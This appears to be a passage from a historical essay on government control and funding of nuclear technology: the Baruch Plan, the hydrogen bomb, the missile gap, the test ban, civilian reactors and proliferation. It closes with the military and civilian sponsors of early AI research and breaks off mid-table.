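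The Authority would spread its plants among countries so that, if the system collapsed and each government seized those on its soil, no country would be far ahead. Governments could still run power reactors on "denatured" fuel, which the Authority would make useless in a bomb by mixing in other isotopes. Denaturing was the plan's weakest point because a country with an enrichment plant can take the unwanted isotopes out of uranium again, as the consultants acknowledged. Twelve days after publication, the State Department had to issue a press statement responding to public questions about how much protection denaturing gave.

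Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch said he would not be a "messenger boy" for someone else's plan, and changed it. In his speech of 14 June 1946, *The Baruch Plan*, he kept international control of the dangerous plants and gave the Authority the sole right to do research on atomic explosives, but left more of the mining and refining to private firms. He also added punishments. Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council could veto action, but Baruch argued that no country should be able to veto its own punishment, because a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within a year. *Time* reported that delegates privately called this "unrealistic".

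Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan that put disarmament first.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| International ownership or control | Ownership of mines, refineries and plants for bomb material | Control of dangerous plants and ore supplies, with more room for private firms | None, only two UN committees |
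| Early steps | Set up the Authority and share information in stages | Survey every country's uranium and thorium | Ban atomic weapons |
| When American bombs go | In the last stage | Once controls and punishments work | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Penalties | Left open | Swift international punishment | Each country's own laws |
| Veto | Left open | None for violators | Kept |

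Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to surveyors while American factories went on making bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. In December 1946 ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan also needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, so the abstentions ended its chances.

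### Why the plans failed

Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, blamed the order of the steps in Baruch's plan. He compared the negotiation to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and Baruch was asking it to show both before the United States decided whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, since the United States could have withdrawn after the survey having given up very little.

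Other explanations concern what each side wanted. Stalin had committed himself to a Soviet bomb after Hiroshima and did not want foreign inspectors in the country. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. On the American side, the armed forces wanted atomic bombs to offset the larger Soviet army, and by mid-1946 Truman's administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda. Few American officials feared an arms race, because they expected the United States to be the only country with the bomb for years.

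Even if both governments had wanted a deal, inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which Soviet sites to bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan faced so many obstacles that better policymaking would probably not have saved it, though they acknowledge that historians know much less about the Soviet side. They also agree with critics who thought the veto Baruch fought over was strategically irrelevant, since the only real sanction against a great power that broke the treaty was war, and a UN vote would neither have prevented nor caused one.

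The evidence does not clearly show whether this was a stag hunt spoiled by distrust or a prisoner's dilemma. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would certainly not have given up his own bomb, which suggests that Stalin preferred to arm whatever the Americans did. But Gromyko added that Stalin understood Truman would keep his bombs too, and a leader who believed that would arm in either game.

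Secrecy made the Americans too confident. After November 1945, Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. He based this partly on a secret American effort to buy up the world's good uranium ore, which he could not tell his critics about. Vannevar Bush and his colleague James Conant had warned in 1944 that another country could catch up within four years, but secrecy rules kept them from arguing the point openly. The armed forces were also badly informed. A war plan of January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, but the country had about seven at the end of that year.

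Groves could also be careless with information. Days after Hiroshima, he allowed the publication of the Smyth Report, an official account of how the project had made the bomb, partly to show scientists what they could safely discuss. The Soviet secret police had 30,000 copies of a translation printed. The report's first edition mentioned that reactors at Hanford had suffered an unexpected "poisoning", a build-up of fission products that absorb neutrons. Groves cut the reference from the next edition, and Soviet readers who compared the two editions saw what he had wanted to hide.

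Several American generals favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb while the United States still had a monopoly, and for a time so did the philosopher Bertrand Russell. But the United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and little information about targets. Zaidi and Dafoe think that complacency about the Soviet programme also reduced the pressure for an attack, and that good intelligence about its progress might have increased it.

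### The Soviet test and the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. That July, the CIA had estimated mid-1953 as the most probable date. The bomb was nearly a copy of the American plutonium design that Fuchs had passed on, but spies could not supply uranium or build reactors. Soviet engineers had started their first reactor in December 1946, fuelled partly with uranium seized in Germany, and had found more ore in Central Asia and Eastern Europe than Groves thought they could use. This fits the estimate, mentioned earlier, that espionage saved them only a year or two.

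The test revived an American proposal for a hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission bomb to heat and compress forms of hydrogen until their nuclei fuse. It can be far more powerful than any fission bomb. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to start an all-out programme. All eight who attended advised against it, because nobody yet knew how to make the weapon work and the effort would take reactor capacity away from fission bombs. Six added that the bomb might become a weapon of genocide and that the United States should never make one.

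In a separate opinion, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi also condemned the weapon, but they wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They argued that no country could be confident that a hydrogen bomb would work without testing it, that other countries could detect the test, and that existing atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate. In stag hunt terms, detection and the ability to retaliate would have limited how much the United States could lose by wrongly trusting the Soviet Union.

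Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence argued that the Soviet Union would build a hydrogen bomb even if the United States did not. On 31 January 1950 Truman asked his advisers whether the Russians could build one. They said yes, and he decided to go ahead after a meeting of about seven minutes. The first full American test, in November 1952, was about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb that used fusion in August 1953 and one comparable in design to the American weapon in November 1955.

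Soviet scientists had begun studying the hydrogen bomb before Truman decided to pursue it. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet weapon and later became a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or for stupidity, and would have exploited it either way. This is strong evidence against a simple American renunciation, but weaker evidence against Fermi and Rabi's proposal, because they expected a Soviet test to reveal any cheating. Herbert York, a weapons physicist who had worked on the American programme, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could have waited for the Soviet test of 1953 and still have had its own large bomb at about the same time as the Soviet Union.

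Only a few officials and scientists took part in the debate over the hydrogen bomb, and the public first heard of it when a senator let it slip on television. In 1954 the Commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance, partly because he had argued for restraint when advising the government in secret. His opposition to the hydrogen bomb was among the charges.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a warhead to the United States. That October it put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. Over the next two years, US analysts estimated that the Soviet Union could have as many as 500 ICBMs by the early 1960s. According to the CIA's history of its missile estimates (CIA, 1975), analysts began in this period to count launchers as well as missiles, since a missile in a warehouse is no immediate threat,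 and to dispute the size of the Soviet programme with the Air Force.

| Source | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 |
|---|---|
| Estimate of February 1960 | 140 to 200 by the middle of the year |
| Estimate of June 1961 | 50 to 100 |
| Estimate of September 1961 | 10 to 25 |
| Later count of the first type deployed | 4, at one complex |

The February 1960 estimate, which the State Department later published as a *National Intelligence Estimate*, was therefore at least 35 times too high. The Air Force thought the true figure would be near the top of the estimate's range. The September 1961 estimate, *NIE 11–8/1–61*, drew on firmer evidence, including the first good satellite photographs. The figure of four comes from a later estimate in the State Department's series. That estimate found that the Soviet Union had deployed its large first-generation missile at only one complex. The Arms Control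 Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* points out that the United States never had fewer deployed ICBMs than the Soviet Union in these years.

The mistake began when politicians compared the number of missiles that analysts projected Soviet factories could produce with the number the United States actually planned to deploy. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the error by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. In *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, a 1968 talking paper, the CIA argued that its estimates had contributed to the alarm but not caused it, and blamed the impression made by the Soviet launches of 1957. The agency had a motive to say this, since it was explaining its own error. British analysts made better estimates of Soviet ICBMs from much the same raw intelligence, so the American assumptions must have been partly to blame.

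Some Americans also recognised early that the Soviet Union was not ahead in long-range missiles. In April 1960 a working group of officers and intelligence analysts reported that the only operational Soviet ICBM site was the test range at Tyuratam, and its chairman briefed the head of the CIA. John F. Kennedy nevertheless campaigned for president that year on the claim that there was a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Soon after he took office, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no such gap, but Kennedy's administration went on to build about a thousand land-based missiles.

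By the definition used here, the United States was racing, since fear of falling behind had made it speed up. The Soviet Union was bluffing and had not yet begun to build on that scale, though it soon did so in earnest. The State Department's documents put its force at 205 to 235 launchers by mid-1964, when the United States had several times as many. The mistaken belief helps to explain why the American build-up began, but not why it continued after September 1961, when officials knew the true position. By then the armed forces had programmes to protect, and Kennedy had promised voters more missiles.

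### Patent secrecy and the case for delay

From 1940 to 1945 the US Patent Office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications, which stopped the inventors from disclosing or selling their inventions or patenting them abroad. It lifted nearly all of the orders at the end of the war. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, the economist Daniel Gross (2022) used this as a natural experiment to measure how secrecy affects invention. He followed firms whose applications the office had often made secret to see what they patented once the orders ended.

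Those firms moved their patenting away from the fields in which they had received orders, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Some stopped patenting altogether for a time. Gross found these responses strongest among firms that had no part in wartime research, which suggests that government contracts made secrecy easier to bear. Firms also could not sell the secret inventions until the orders ended, and later inventors cited a patent less the longer it had stayed secret. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019) reports, from an earlier version of the study, that secret patents filed in 1945 received 15 per cent more citations than those filed in 1940, which had stayed hidden for years. Citations are a rough measure of use, and a firm that stops patenting may still invent and keep the results to itself.

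Gross also found signs that the orders kept sensitive technology out of public view, as intended. Secrecy could also delay a rival's bomb. The report Oppenheimer drafted in 1946 acknowledged that passing on any part of American knowledge, even its theory, could speed up a rival. If spies saved the Soviet Union one or two years, complete secrecy would have delayed its bomb by about that long. Britain, which had to work largely from its own scientists' knowledge, took less than six years from deciding to build a bomb to testing one. Secrecy could therefore gain the United States a few years against a determined state with good physicists, but not the twenty that Groves promised. Meanwhile, it misled American officials about how long their monopoly would last.

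Gross's findings on the harm to invention are harder to apply to nuclear technology. The wartime orders ended after five years at most, whereas Restricted Data stayed secret until the Commission released it. The 1946 Act also abolished patents on inventions useful only for making bomb material or atomic weapons. Both differences suggest greater harm than Gross measured. But few firms could have used a method for shaping plutonium, so secrecy probably did less damage to weapons design than to reactors, which had civilian uses.

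### The test ban of 1963

Stockpiles grew quickly, partly because there was no agreement on control. The United States and the Soviet Union together had over 100 warheads in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959. Testing also became a public concern. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and scientists later found strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions, in milk and in children's teeth.

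The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in 1958 and stopped testing while they talked. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States soon followed. The old disagreement about inspection had blocked a treaty. Instruments abroad could detect explosions in the air but could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 they were asking for seven visits a year. Khrushchev offered at most three, and he feared that inspectors would use even those to spy.

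The negotiators avoided the problem of inspections by leaving out underground tests. The treaty that the three governments signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect the other's tests without entering its territory. The Americans had detected the Soviet bomb test of 1949 this way, when an Air Force plane collected radioactive dust over the Pacific. Gromyko, who had rejected Baruch's proposal for inspectors in 1946, signed for the Soviet Union as foreign minister.

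The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev, and both countries had just finished a large series of atmospheric tests, so they gave up less by signing the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty than they would have two years earlier. The treaty did not end the arms race, and the United States carried out more tests underground after 1963 than it had in all environments before. France and China refused to sign. But two rivals with thousands of warheads had agreed to limit testing, and neither had to trust the other to comply.

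## 1946 to 1980: civilian nuclear power

### Isotopes from a wartime reactor

The first civilian product of the American bomb programme was radioactive isotopes, which are unstable forms of ordinary elements. Doctors can give a patient a little radioactive iodine and measure its radiation to see how the thyroid gland is working, and biologists can use carbon-14 to follow carbon through a living plant. The Manhattan Project had built a reactor at Oak Ridge as a pilot plant for making plutonium. On 2 August 1946, the day after Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, the reactor supplied its first civilian customer, a cancer hospital in St Louis, with a tiny amount of carbon-14.

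Before the war, the Rockefeller Foundation and other civilian donors helped to finance Ernest Lawrence's cyclotrons in California, which made isotopes by firing particles at a target. His brother John used radioactive phosphorus from one of them to treat leukaemia. But cyclotrons made very small quantities at high cost, and no hospital or foundation was going to pay for a reactor. Isotope medicine therefore began independently of the bomb programme, whose reactors later supplied isotopes cheaply and in quantity.

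### Calder Hall

Calder Hall, on the coast of north-west England, began supplying electricity to the national grid in 1956. The Queen opened it that October as a triumph of peaceful technology, but its main product was plutonium for British bombs. Its designers code-named it PIPPA, for "pressurised pile producing power and plutonium". The armed forces wanted more plutonium than the two reactors at neighbouring Windscale could make. Those reactors released their heat through chimneys, whereas at Calder Hall carbon dioxide carried the heat to boilers, which made steam to drive turbines.

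A reactor that makes plutonium for bombs has to run differently from one that makes only electricity. Uranium-238 turns into plutonium-239, the isotope that bomb designers want, after it captures a neutron. If the fuel stays in the reactor, some of the plutonium-239 captures another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which gives off stray neutrons that can set off a bomb too early. A weapons programme therefore removes the fuel after a few months, while a power company leaves it in as long as possible to get more electricity. Calder Hall's operators changed the fuel often until 1964, when they moved mainly to the longer civilian cycle.

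Calder Hall's electricity was a by-product of making plutonium, although selling it made the plutonium cheaper. The British government had already paid for reactors at Windscale that made plutonium but no electricity, and it would have done so again. No power company would have paid for an untried reactor whose electricity cost more than electricity from coal.

Nuclear electricity became an aim in itself with the stations that followed Calder Hall, though engineers still used a reactor designed to produce plutonium. In February 1955, before Calder Hall had started running, the British government announced a programme of twelve civilian nuclear stations because it feared a coal shortage. It tripled the planned capacity in 1957, after the Suez crisis had interrupted oil supplies.

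### From submarines to Shippingport

The design of American power reactors came from the navy. Captain Hyman Rickover wanted a reactor for submarines, which could then stay under water for weeks because a reactor needs no air. The reactor had to be compact, and his team chose a pressurised-water design, in which ordinary water both slows the neutrons and carries away the heat. Ordinary water, which engineers call "light" water to distinguish it from heavy water, absorbs some neutrons, so the fuel needs a higher share of uranium-235 than natural uranium contains. The United States could supply such fuel because it had built enrichment plants for the bomb. The first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, went to sea in January 1955.

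Rickover's team was also designing a reactor for an aircraft carrier. When Eisenhower's administration cancelled the project in 1953 to save money, the Atomic Energy Commission asked Rickover to turn the design into a power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. Duquesne Light, a Pittsburgh utility, provided the site and the turbine and put $5 million towards the reactor, and the Commission paid for most of the rest. The station started up in December 1957. It could supply 60 megawatts, at about ten times the cost of electricity from coal.

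Shippingport comes closer than most cases to a joint venture, since no utility would have built it alone and the navy contributed the earlier design work. It was not strictly a by-product, because the military had stopped paying for the reactor before anyone decided to build the station.

### Did the navy lock in the wrong reactor?

Light-water reactors came to dominate the world market, although in the 1950s gas-cooled reactors like Calder Hall's had seemed likely to win, according to *Nuclear Engineering International*. The economist Robin Cowan argued in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) that light water prevailed largely because the US Navy had adopted it early and developed it heavily, even though it was considered inferior to other designs for generating power.

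Cowan's explanation relies on increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. One source is learning by doing. Engineers who have built several reactors of one kind can usually build the next more cheaply, and operators and regulators become familiar with the design. An early lead therefore tends to grow, and subsidies can extend it. The US government paid for research on light water and helped European utilities buy American reactors under a 1958 agreement. In the mid-1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold about a dozen plants at fixed prices that turned out to be well below cost.

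A made-up example shows how an inferior design can win. Suppose the first light-water plant costs 100 and the first gas-cooled plant costs 90, and that the cost of each design falls by 10 per cent every time the number of plants built to that design doubles.

| Plant of its type | Light water | Gas-cooled |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 90 |
| Second | 90 | 81 |
| Fourth | 81 | 73 |
| Eighth | 73 | 66 |
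| Sixteenth | 66 | 59 |

Suppose gas-cooled reactors are cheaper than light-water reactors when the same number of each has been built, but the navy has already built eight light-water reactors when the first power company places an order. The company can pay about 72 units for the ninth light-water plant or 90 for the first gas-cooled one. It chooses light water, which makes light water even cheaper for the next customer.

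The two designs would cost the same after eight gas-cooled orders in a row, since the eighth gas-cooled plant and the sixteenth light-water plant both cost 66. But those eight plants would together cost 45 more than eight further light-water plants, and savings on later plants would not recover that extra cost until about the 26th gas-cooled plant. No single utility would accept that loss for the benefit of its successors, but a government might if it knew that gas cooling was better.

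That condition is very uncertain, and in 1995 the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis based a general criticism of lock-in stories on this kind of uncertainty. They argued that lock-in is a costly mistake only if someone could have known at the time that another choice was better. In the 1960s nobody knew which reactor would be cheapest after decades of construction. Britain stayed with gas cooling, and its experience does not suggest that other countries would have saved money by doing the same. Dungeness B, the first commercial station of Britain's second gas-cooled design, did not produce electricity until 1983, eighteen years after it was ordered. Cowan's supporters can answer that Britain built too few of these reactors to learn much.

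There is also little evidence that experience made light-water plants cheaper to build in the United States. Construction costs rose during the 1970s as utilities built more of these plants, partly because safety rules became stricter. If experience gave light-water reactors an advantage, it probably came more from familiarity and customers' confidence than from lower construction costs.

The weapons programme, as well as the navy, influenced the choice of reactor. Enrichment plants built for weapons could also supply fuel for power reactors, and the United States sold this fuel cheaply abroad. According to *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017), it did so to steer other countries towards light-water reactors, which were harder to use for a weapons programme. Canada, which had no enrichment plants, developed and exported heavy-water reactors that run on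 natural uranium. The navy's lead explains why American firms had a light-water reactor ready to sell, but it is much less certain that civilian customers got a worse reactor as a result.

### Atoms for Peace and private industry

On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and bomb material to an international agency. The agency would use it for medicine, farming and electricity, especially in countries short of power. The proposal became known as Atoms for Peace.

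The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made reactors a government monopoly and stopped nearly all nuclear cooperation with other countries. In August 1954 Congress replaced it with a new Act that let private companies build and own reactors under licence and gave them access to some Restricted Data. The new Act also let the government share civilian technology with countries that promised not to use it for weapons. The Atomic Energy Commission owned the reactor fuel until Congress permitted private ownership in 1964.

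Companies were slow to use their new freedom because an accident could bankrupt them. A study for the Commission in 1957 estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. Insurers would cover only $60 million. That September Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which committed the government to pay up to $500 million beyond the private insurance. The act also limited total claims from an accident to the combined $560 million, 8 per cent of the property damage in the study's worst case. Manufacturers had told Congress that they would not continue without such protection.

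In 1957, private buyers would not have paid for nuclear power on their own. Ten years later, it was less clear whether they would have. American utilities ordered about fifty reactors in 1966 and 1967 for commercial reasons, but the government had spent two decades developing the technology, and the utilities still had the liability cap.

### Aim, diplomatic instrument or cover

The timing of Atoms for Peace suggests that its purpose was partly diplomatic. Eisenhower announced it four months after the Soviet Union tested a bomb that used fusion, and he wanted to show neutral countries that the United States had more to offer than weapons. The American stockpile grew more than tenfold during his presidency, so critics have also called the programme a cover for rearmament.

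Internal documents support the diplomatic reading. In a 1957 paper quoted by Miller, the National Security Council expected American leadership in civilian nuclear technology to make other countries readier to accept controls on bomb material. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, found that suppliers' strategic interests explained civilian nuclear agreements much better than concern about the spread of weapons did. According to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of his book *Atomic Assistance*, he describes such aid as a way to strengthen alliances, limit rivals' influence and secure oil. His cases include American aid to Iran from 1957 to 1979 and Soviet aid to Libya from 1975 to 1986.

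Recipient countries had their own reasons for adopting nuclear power. Japan, which imported most of its energy, took it up in the 1960s to become less dependent on foreign suppliers. Miller lists 28 states that ran or began building power reactors between 1945 and 2009 and never took important steps towards a bomb, including Belgium, Canada, Finland, Japan and Spain. Some never finished their reactors, and several inherited theirs when the Soviet Union or Czechoslovakia broke up. Four of the 28 had at least seriously considered a bomb, but only Romania had started its power programme before doing so. Most of these countries wanted nuclear technology for civilian power.

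Elsewhere, civilian nuclear power did serve military plans. French officials chose gas-cooled reactors that could make weapons-grade plutonium without foreign supplies, and used them for both bombs and electricity. South Africa justified an enrichment plant as part of its energy programme and then used it to enrich uranium for bombs.

Sweden also planned to get electricity and weapons plutonium from the same reactors, but the plan failed. In the late 1940s its planners made electricity the main aim and plutonium a by-product. By the early 1960s they were relying on heavy water from the United States, and using it for weapons would have broken the spirit of their agreement with Washington. They would also have needed a reprocessing plant to extract plutonium from used fuel, and their power programme was too small to justify one before 1975. By 1963 officials had concluded that light-water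 reactors made more financial sense, but these needed enriched fuel from the United States, which came with American inspections. Miller treats this dependence on the United States as one of several reasons why Sweden never built a bomb.

The United States used the same dependence more forcefully in the 1970s against Taiwan and South Korea, which had both started weapons programmes shortly before their power programmes. Most Taiwanese officials at a 1977 meeting said they had to accept American demands because they expected half the island's electricity to come from reactors whose fuel the United States controlled. Both governments gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s. Fear of losing American military protection and aid was also a major reason.

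### India's test and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The international agency that Eisenhower had proposed opened in Vienna in 1957 as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its main task became safeguards, which means checking that governments are not diverting civilian material to weapons. It never became the large bank of nuclear material he had described. Governments report how much uranium and plutonium they have at each plant. Inspectors compare these records with their own measurements and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved material between visits, but they cannot stop a government from taking it.

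In its early years the agency could inspect only the plants and material that governments had placed under its safeguards. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, extended inspections to all the nuclear material in most member states. Under the treaty, states that had not tested a bomb before 1967 promise never to acquire one and to accept safeguards. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all members agree to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

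The Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves enrichment and reprocessing plants under national control, which the Acheson-Lilienthal report had rejected in 1946. A member can build such plants for civilian purposes and come close to making a bomb without breaking the rules. Iran later relied on Article IV in this way. In June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear programme, carrying out what the Belfer Center (2025) calls long-standing threats.

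India refused to join the treaty, and on 18 May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s and that used American heavy water. India had promised both countries that it would use the reactor and the heavy water only for peaceful purposes. The agreements predated the IAEA, so its inspectors had no access to the reactor. The Indian government said it had kept its promise because the test was a "peaceful nuclear explosion" of the kind that the United States and the Soviet Union had studied for digging canals and harbours.

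Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common rules. In 1978 Congress made American nuclear exports conditional on safeguards at all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, whoever had supplied them. The other suppliers adopted this condition only in 1992.

### Does civilian aid spread the bomb?

Political scientists have used statistics to test whether India's case was typical. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) collected more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced threats to their security. This held even for help that seems harmless, such as training scientists, and he concluded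 that no form of nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

Miller asked more narrowly whether countries with power reactors are more likely to seek weapons. For each country and year from 1954 to 2000, he recorded whether the country had a power reactor and whether it began a weapons programme the following year.

| Country's position in a given year | Country-years | Chance of starting a weapons programme |
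|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% |
| None operating or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% |

The two definitions of a power programme give opposite results. When Miller included reactors under construction, the chance of a weapons programme was more than twice as high in countries with a power programme as in those without one, a difference just short of the usual standards of statistical significance. But countries that build reactors are also richer and more industrial, which makes it easier for them to build bombs. Once he allowed for industry and income, the odds were 40 per cent higher in countries with a power programme. They were about seven times as high in countries with a strong industrial base. He ran nine models using three measures of power programmes.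 In seven of them, power programmes were associated with a lower risk of weapons programmes, but he could not reliably distinguish the effect from zero in any of the nine.

Those percentages imply that the data set contains only 15 new weapons programmes, that four of them began in countries with a reactor operating or under construction, and that only one of those four countries had a working reactor. Miller acknowledges that so few cases limit what his tests can detect. The tests are good evidence against a very large effect, but they could easily miss an increase of 40 per cent.

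Miller also found little difference in success rates. Of the nine countries that sought weapons alongside a power programme, four obtained them, compared with three of the eight that did so without one. He put North Korea in the group without a power programme because construction of its only true power reactors had stopped before its first nuclear test. Moving it to the other group widens the gap, to 50 per cent with a power programme and about 29 per cent without.

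Miller's explanation is that power programmes make a bomb technically easier to build but politically harder. They attract the attention of foreign intelligence agencies and rely on supplies that other governments can cut off. In 60 declassified American assessments, analysts underestimated the weapons programme 15 per cent of the time if the country had a power programme and 52 per cent of the time if it did not. However, the declassified assessments may be unrepresentative. Among countries seeking weapons, those with power programmes faced American sanctions in 29 per cent of years, compared with 9 per cent for the rest. Israel, which had no power programme to lose, secretly built a reactor and a reprocessing plant with French help from the late 1950s.

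The two findings conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them, because they measure different things. Fuhrmann's agreements include research reactors and training, which Miller leaves out. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Scientists can learn to handle plutonium by using a research reactor, without their country's economy coming to depend on imported fuel, and a research reactor produced the plutonium for India's bomb. Fuhrmann's result has a different weakness, which is that a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to seek civilian help. Both results are consistent with India's case, where the plutonium came from aid and suppliers had little power to punish its use, and with Sweden's, where dependence created by civilian power helped to keep the country from building a bomb.

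## 1950 to 1969: who paid for early AI

The first power reactors came from military designs that already worked, but early AI started with only a few researchers who thought computers could do more than arithmetic. Private institutions paid for their first meeting, and the American armed forces paid for most of the work that followed.

### The Dartmouth workshop

In 1950 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, published two articles on how to program a computer to play chess. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing, traces AI research to these articles. The articles inspired John McCarthy, a mathematician at Princeton. In 1953 Shannon arranged for McCarthy and another mathematician, Marvin Minsky, to work at Bell Labs.

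In 1955 McCarthy, then teaching at Dartmouth College, asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer gathering there of researchers on machine intelligence. Two of its officials doubted the plan, and one pushed him to invite a wider range of people. McCarthy and Shannon rewrote the proposal with Minsky and Nathaniel Rochester, the chief designer of IBM's 701 computer. The proposal gave the field its name and rested on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The foundation granted $7,500, mainly for the academics' salaries and expenses, and the companies paid their own researchers.

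No government agency contributed to the 1956 workshop, but its private sponsors had close ties to the military. Federal contracts paid for more than half of IBM's research and development in the 1950s, and the Defense Department supported about a quarter of the transistor research at Bell Labs. The historian Thomas Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM that IBM sold Rochester's 701, informally called the "Defense Calculator", almost entirely to government agencies and defence contractors. This money strengthened both companies in computing, but the workshop itself was not a military project.

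After the workshop, IBM welcomed McCarthy to its laboratories, and Rochester helped him develop LISP, which became an important programming language for AI. But the company's interest soon faded. An internal report of about 1960 argued strongly against broad support for AI, and IBM kept only smaller projects, such as chess and checkers programs. Civilian sponsors paid for AI from the start, but only for a summer meeting and a few researchers' time.

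### RAND, the Navy and MIT

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon came to Dartmouth to report on the Logic Theorist, which many people regard as the first successful AI program. It proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had derived parts of mathematics from logical axioms. The program worked backwards from a theorem, looking for an axiom or an earlier theorem that would yield it in one step, because trying every possible sequence of steps would have taken far too long. If it found none, it looked for a simpler statement that implied the theorem and tried to prove that. Researchers use the word "heuristics" for rules of thumb like these, which are efficient but can fail.

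Newell worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that the Air Force had set up, and Simon was a professor at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh and a consultant to RAND. The Air Force paid for almost all of the project, including the computer that RAND's Clifford Shaw programmed for it. Part of the idea also came from military work. Newell had helped create a laboratory at RAND that simulated an air defence centre and used a calculating machine to print imitation radar maps. Simon later recalled that seeing the machine arrange symbols, instead of calculating with numbers, made him think a machine could imitate reasoning.

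Simon wanted to understand how people make decisions. The work had no direct military purpose, since the Air Force had no use for proofs from *Principia*. Newell later stressed that their work followed the programme of Simon's business school at Carnegie, which was trying to make the study of management more mathematical. But the school's main supporters included the Navy, the Air Force and the Ford Foundation.

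The Navy supported a different approach, the neural network, which learns from examples by strengthening some of its connections or units. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, called his version the perceptron. Its light sensors were connected at random to two groups of "association units". One group pushed the machine towards answering 1 and the other towards 0. Units grew stronger when they were active, and those in the group that produced the answer gained the most.

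An experimenter would teach a perceptron to tell squares from circles by forcing it to answer 1 for a series of squares and 0 for a series of circles. A new square would tend to activate units that earlier squares had strengthened, so the machine would usually answer 1. Rosenblatt calculated that a perceptron with 100 units in each group, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles, would be right 92 per cent of the time on figures it had already seen and 85 per cent on new ones.

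Rosenblatt (1958) reported that his laboratory had run the perceptron project internally for over a year before the Office of Naval Research began to support it in July 1957. The uses he foresaw were mostly civilian, such as reading handwriting, translating speech and summarising library articles, though he also mentioned automatic pilots and recognising types of aircraft. The laboratory was not purely civilian, however, and Rosenblatt had also worked there on weapon control systems. Later, the Air Force helped with the first purpose-built perceptron, and the Atomic Energy Commission gave him access to a computing centre in New York. In *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt (1962) still insisted that the perceptron was "first and foremost a brain model" and complained about newspapers that had presented it as the Navy's Frankenstein monster.

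McCarthy and Minsky started an AI project at MIT in 1957 or 1958 (accounts differ) on the basis of a conversation with Jerome Wiesner, who ran the Research Laboratory of Electronics. They asked for a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch (a machine for making punched cards). In return, they agreed to supervise some of the six mathematics students the laboratory had promised to support. The armed forces funded the laboratory, so they paid for the project without having chosen it.

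| Work | Where the idea arose | Who paid | Military use intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth workshop, 1956 | Universities and company laboratories | Rockefeller Foundation, Bell Labs, IBM | None |
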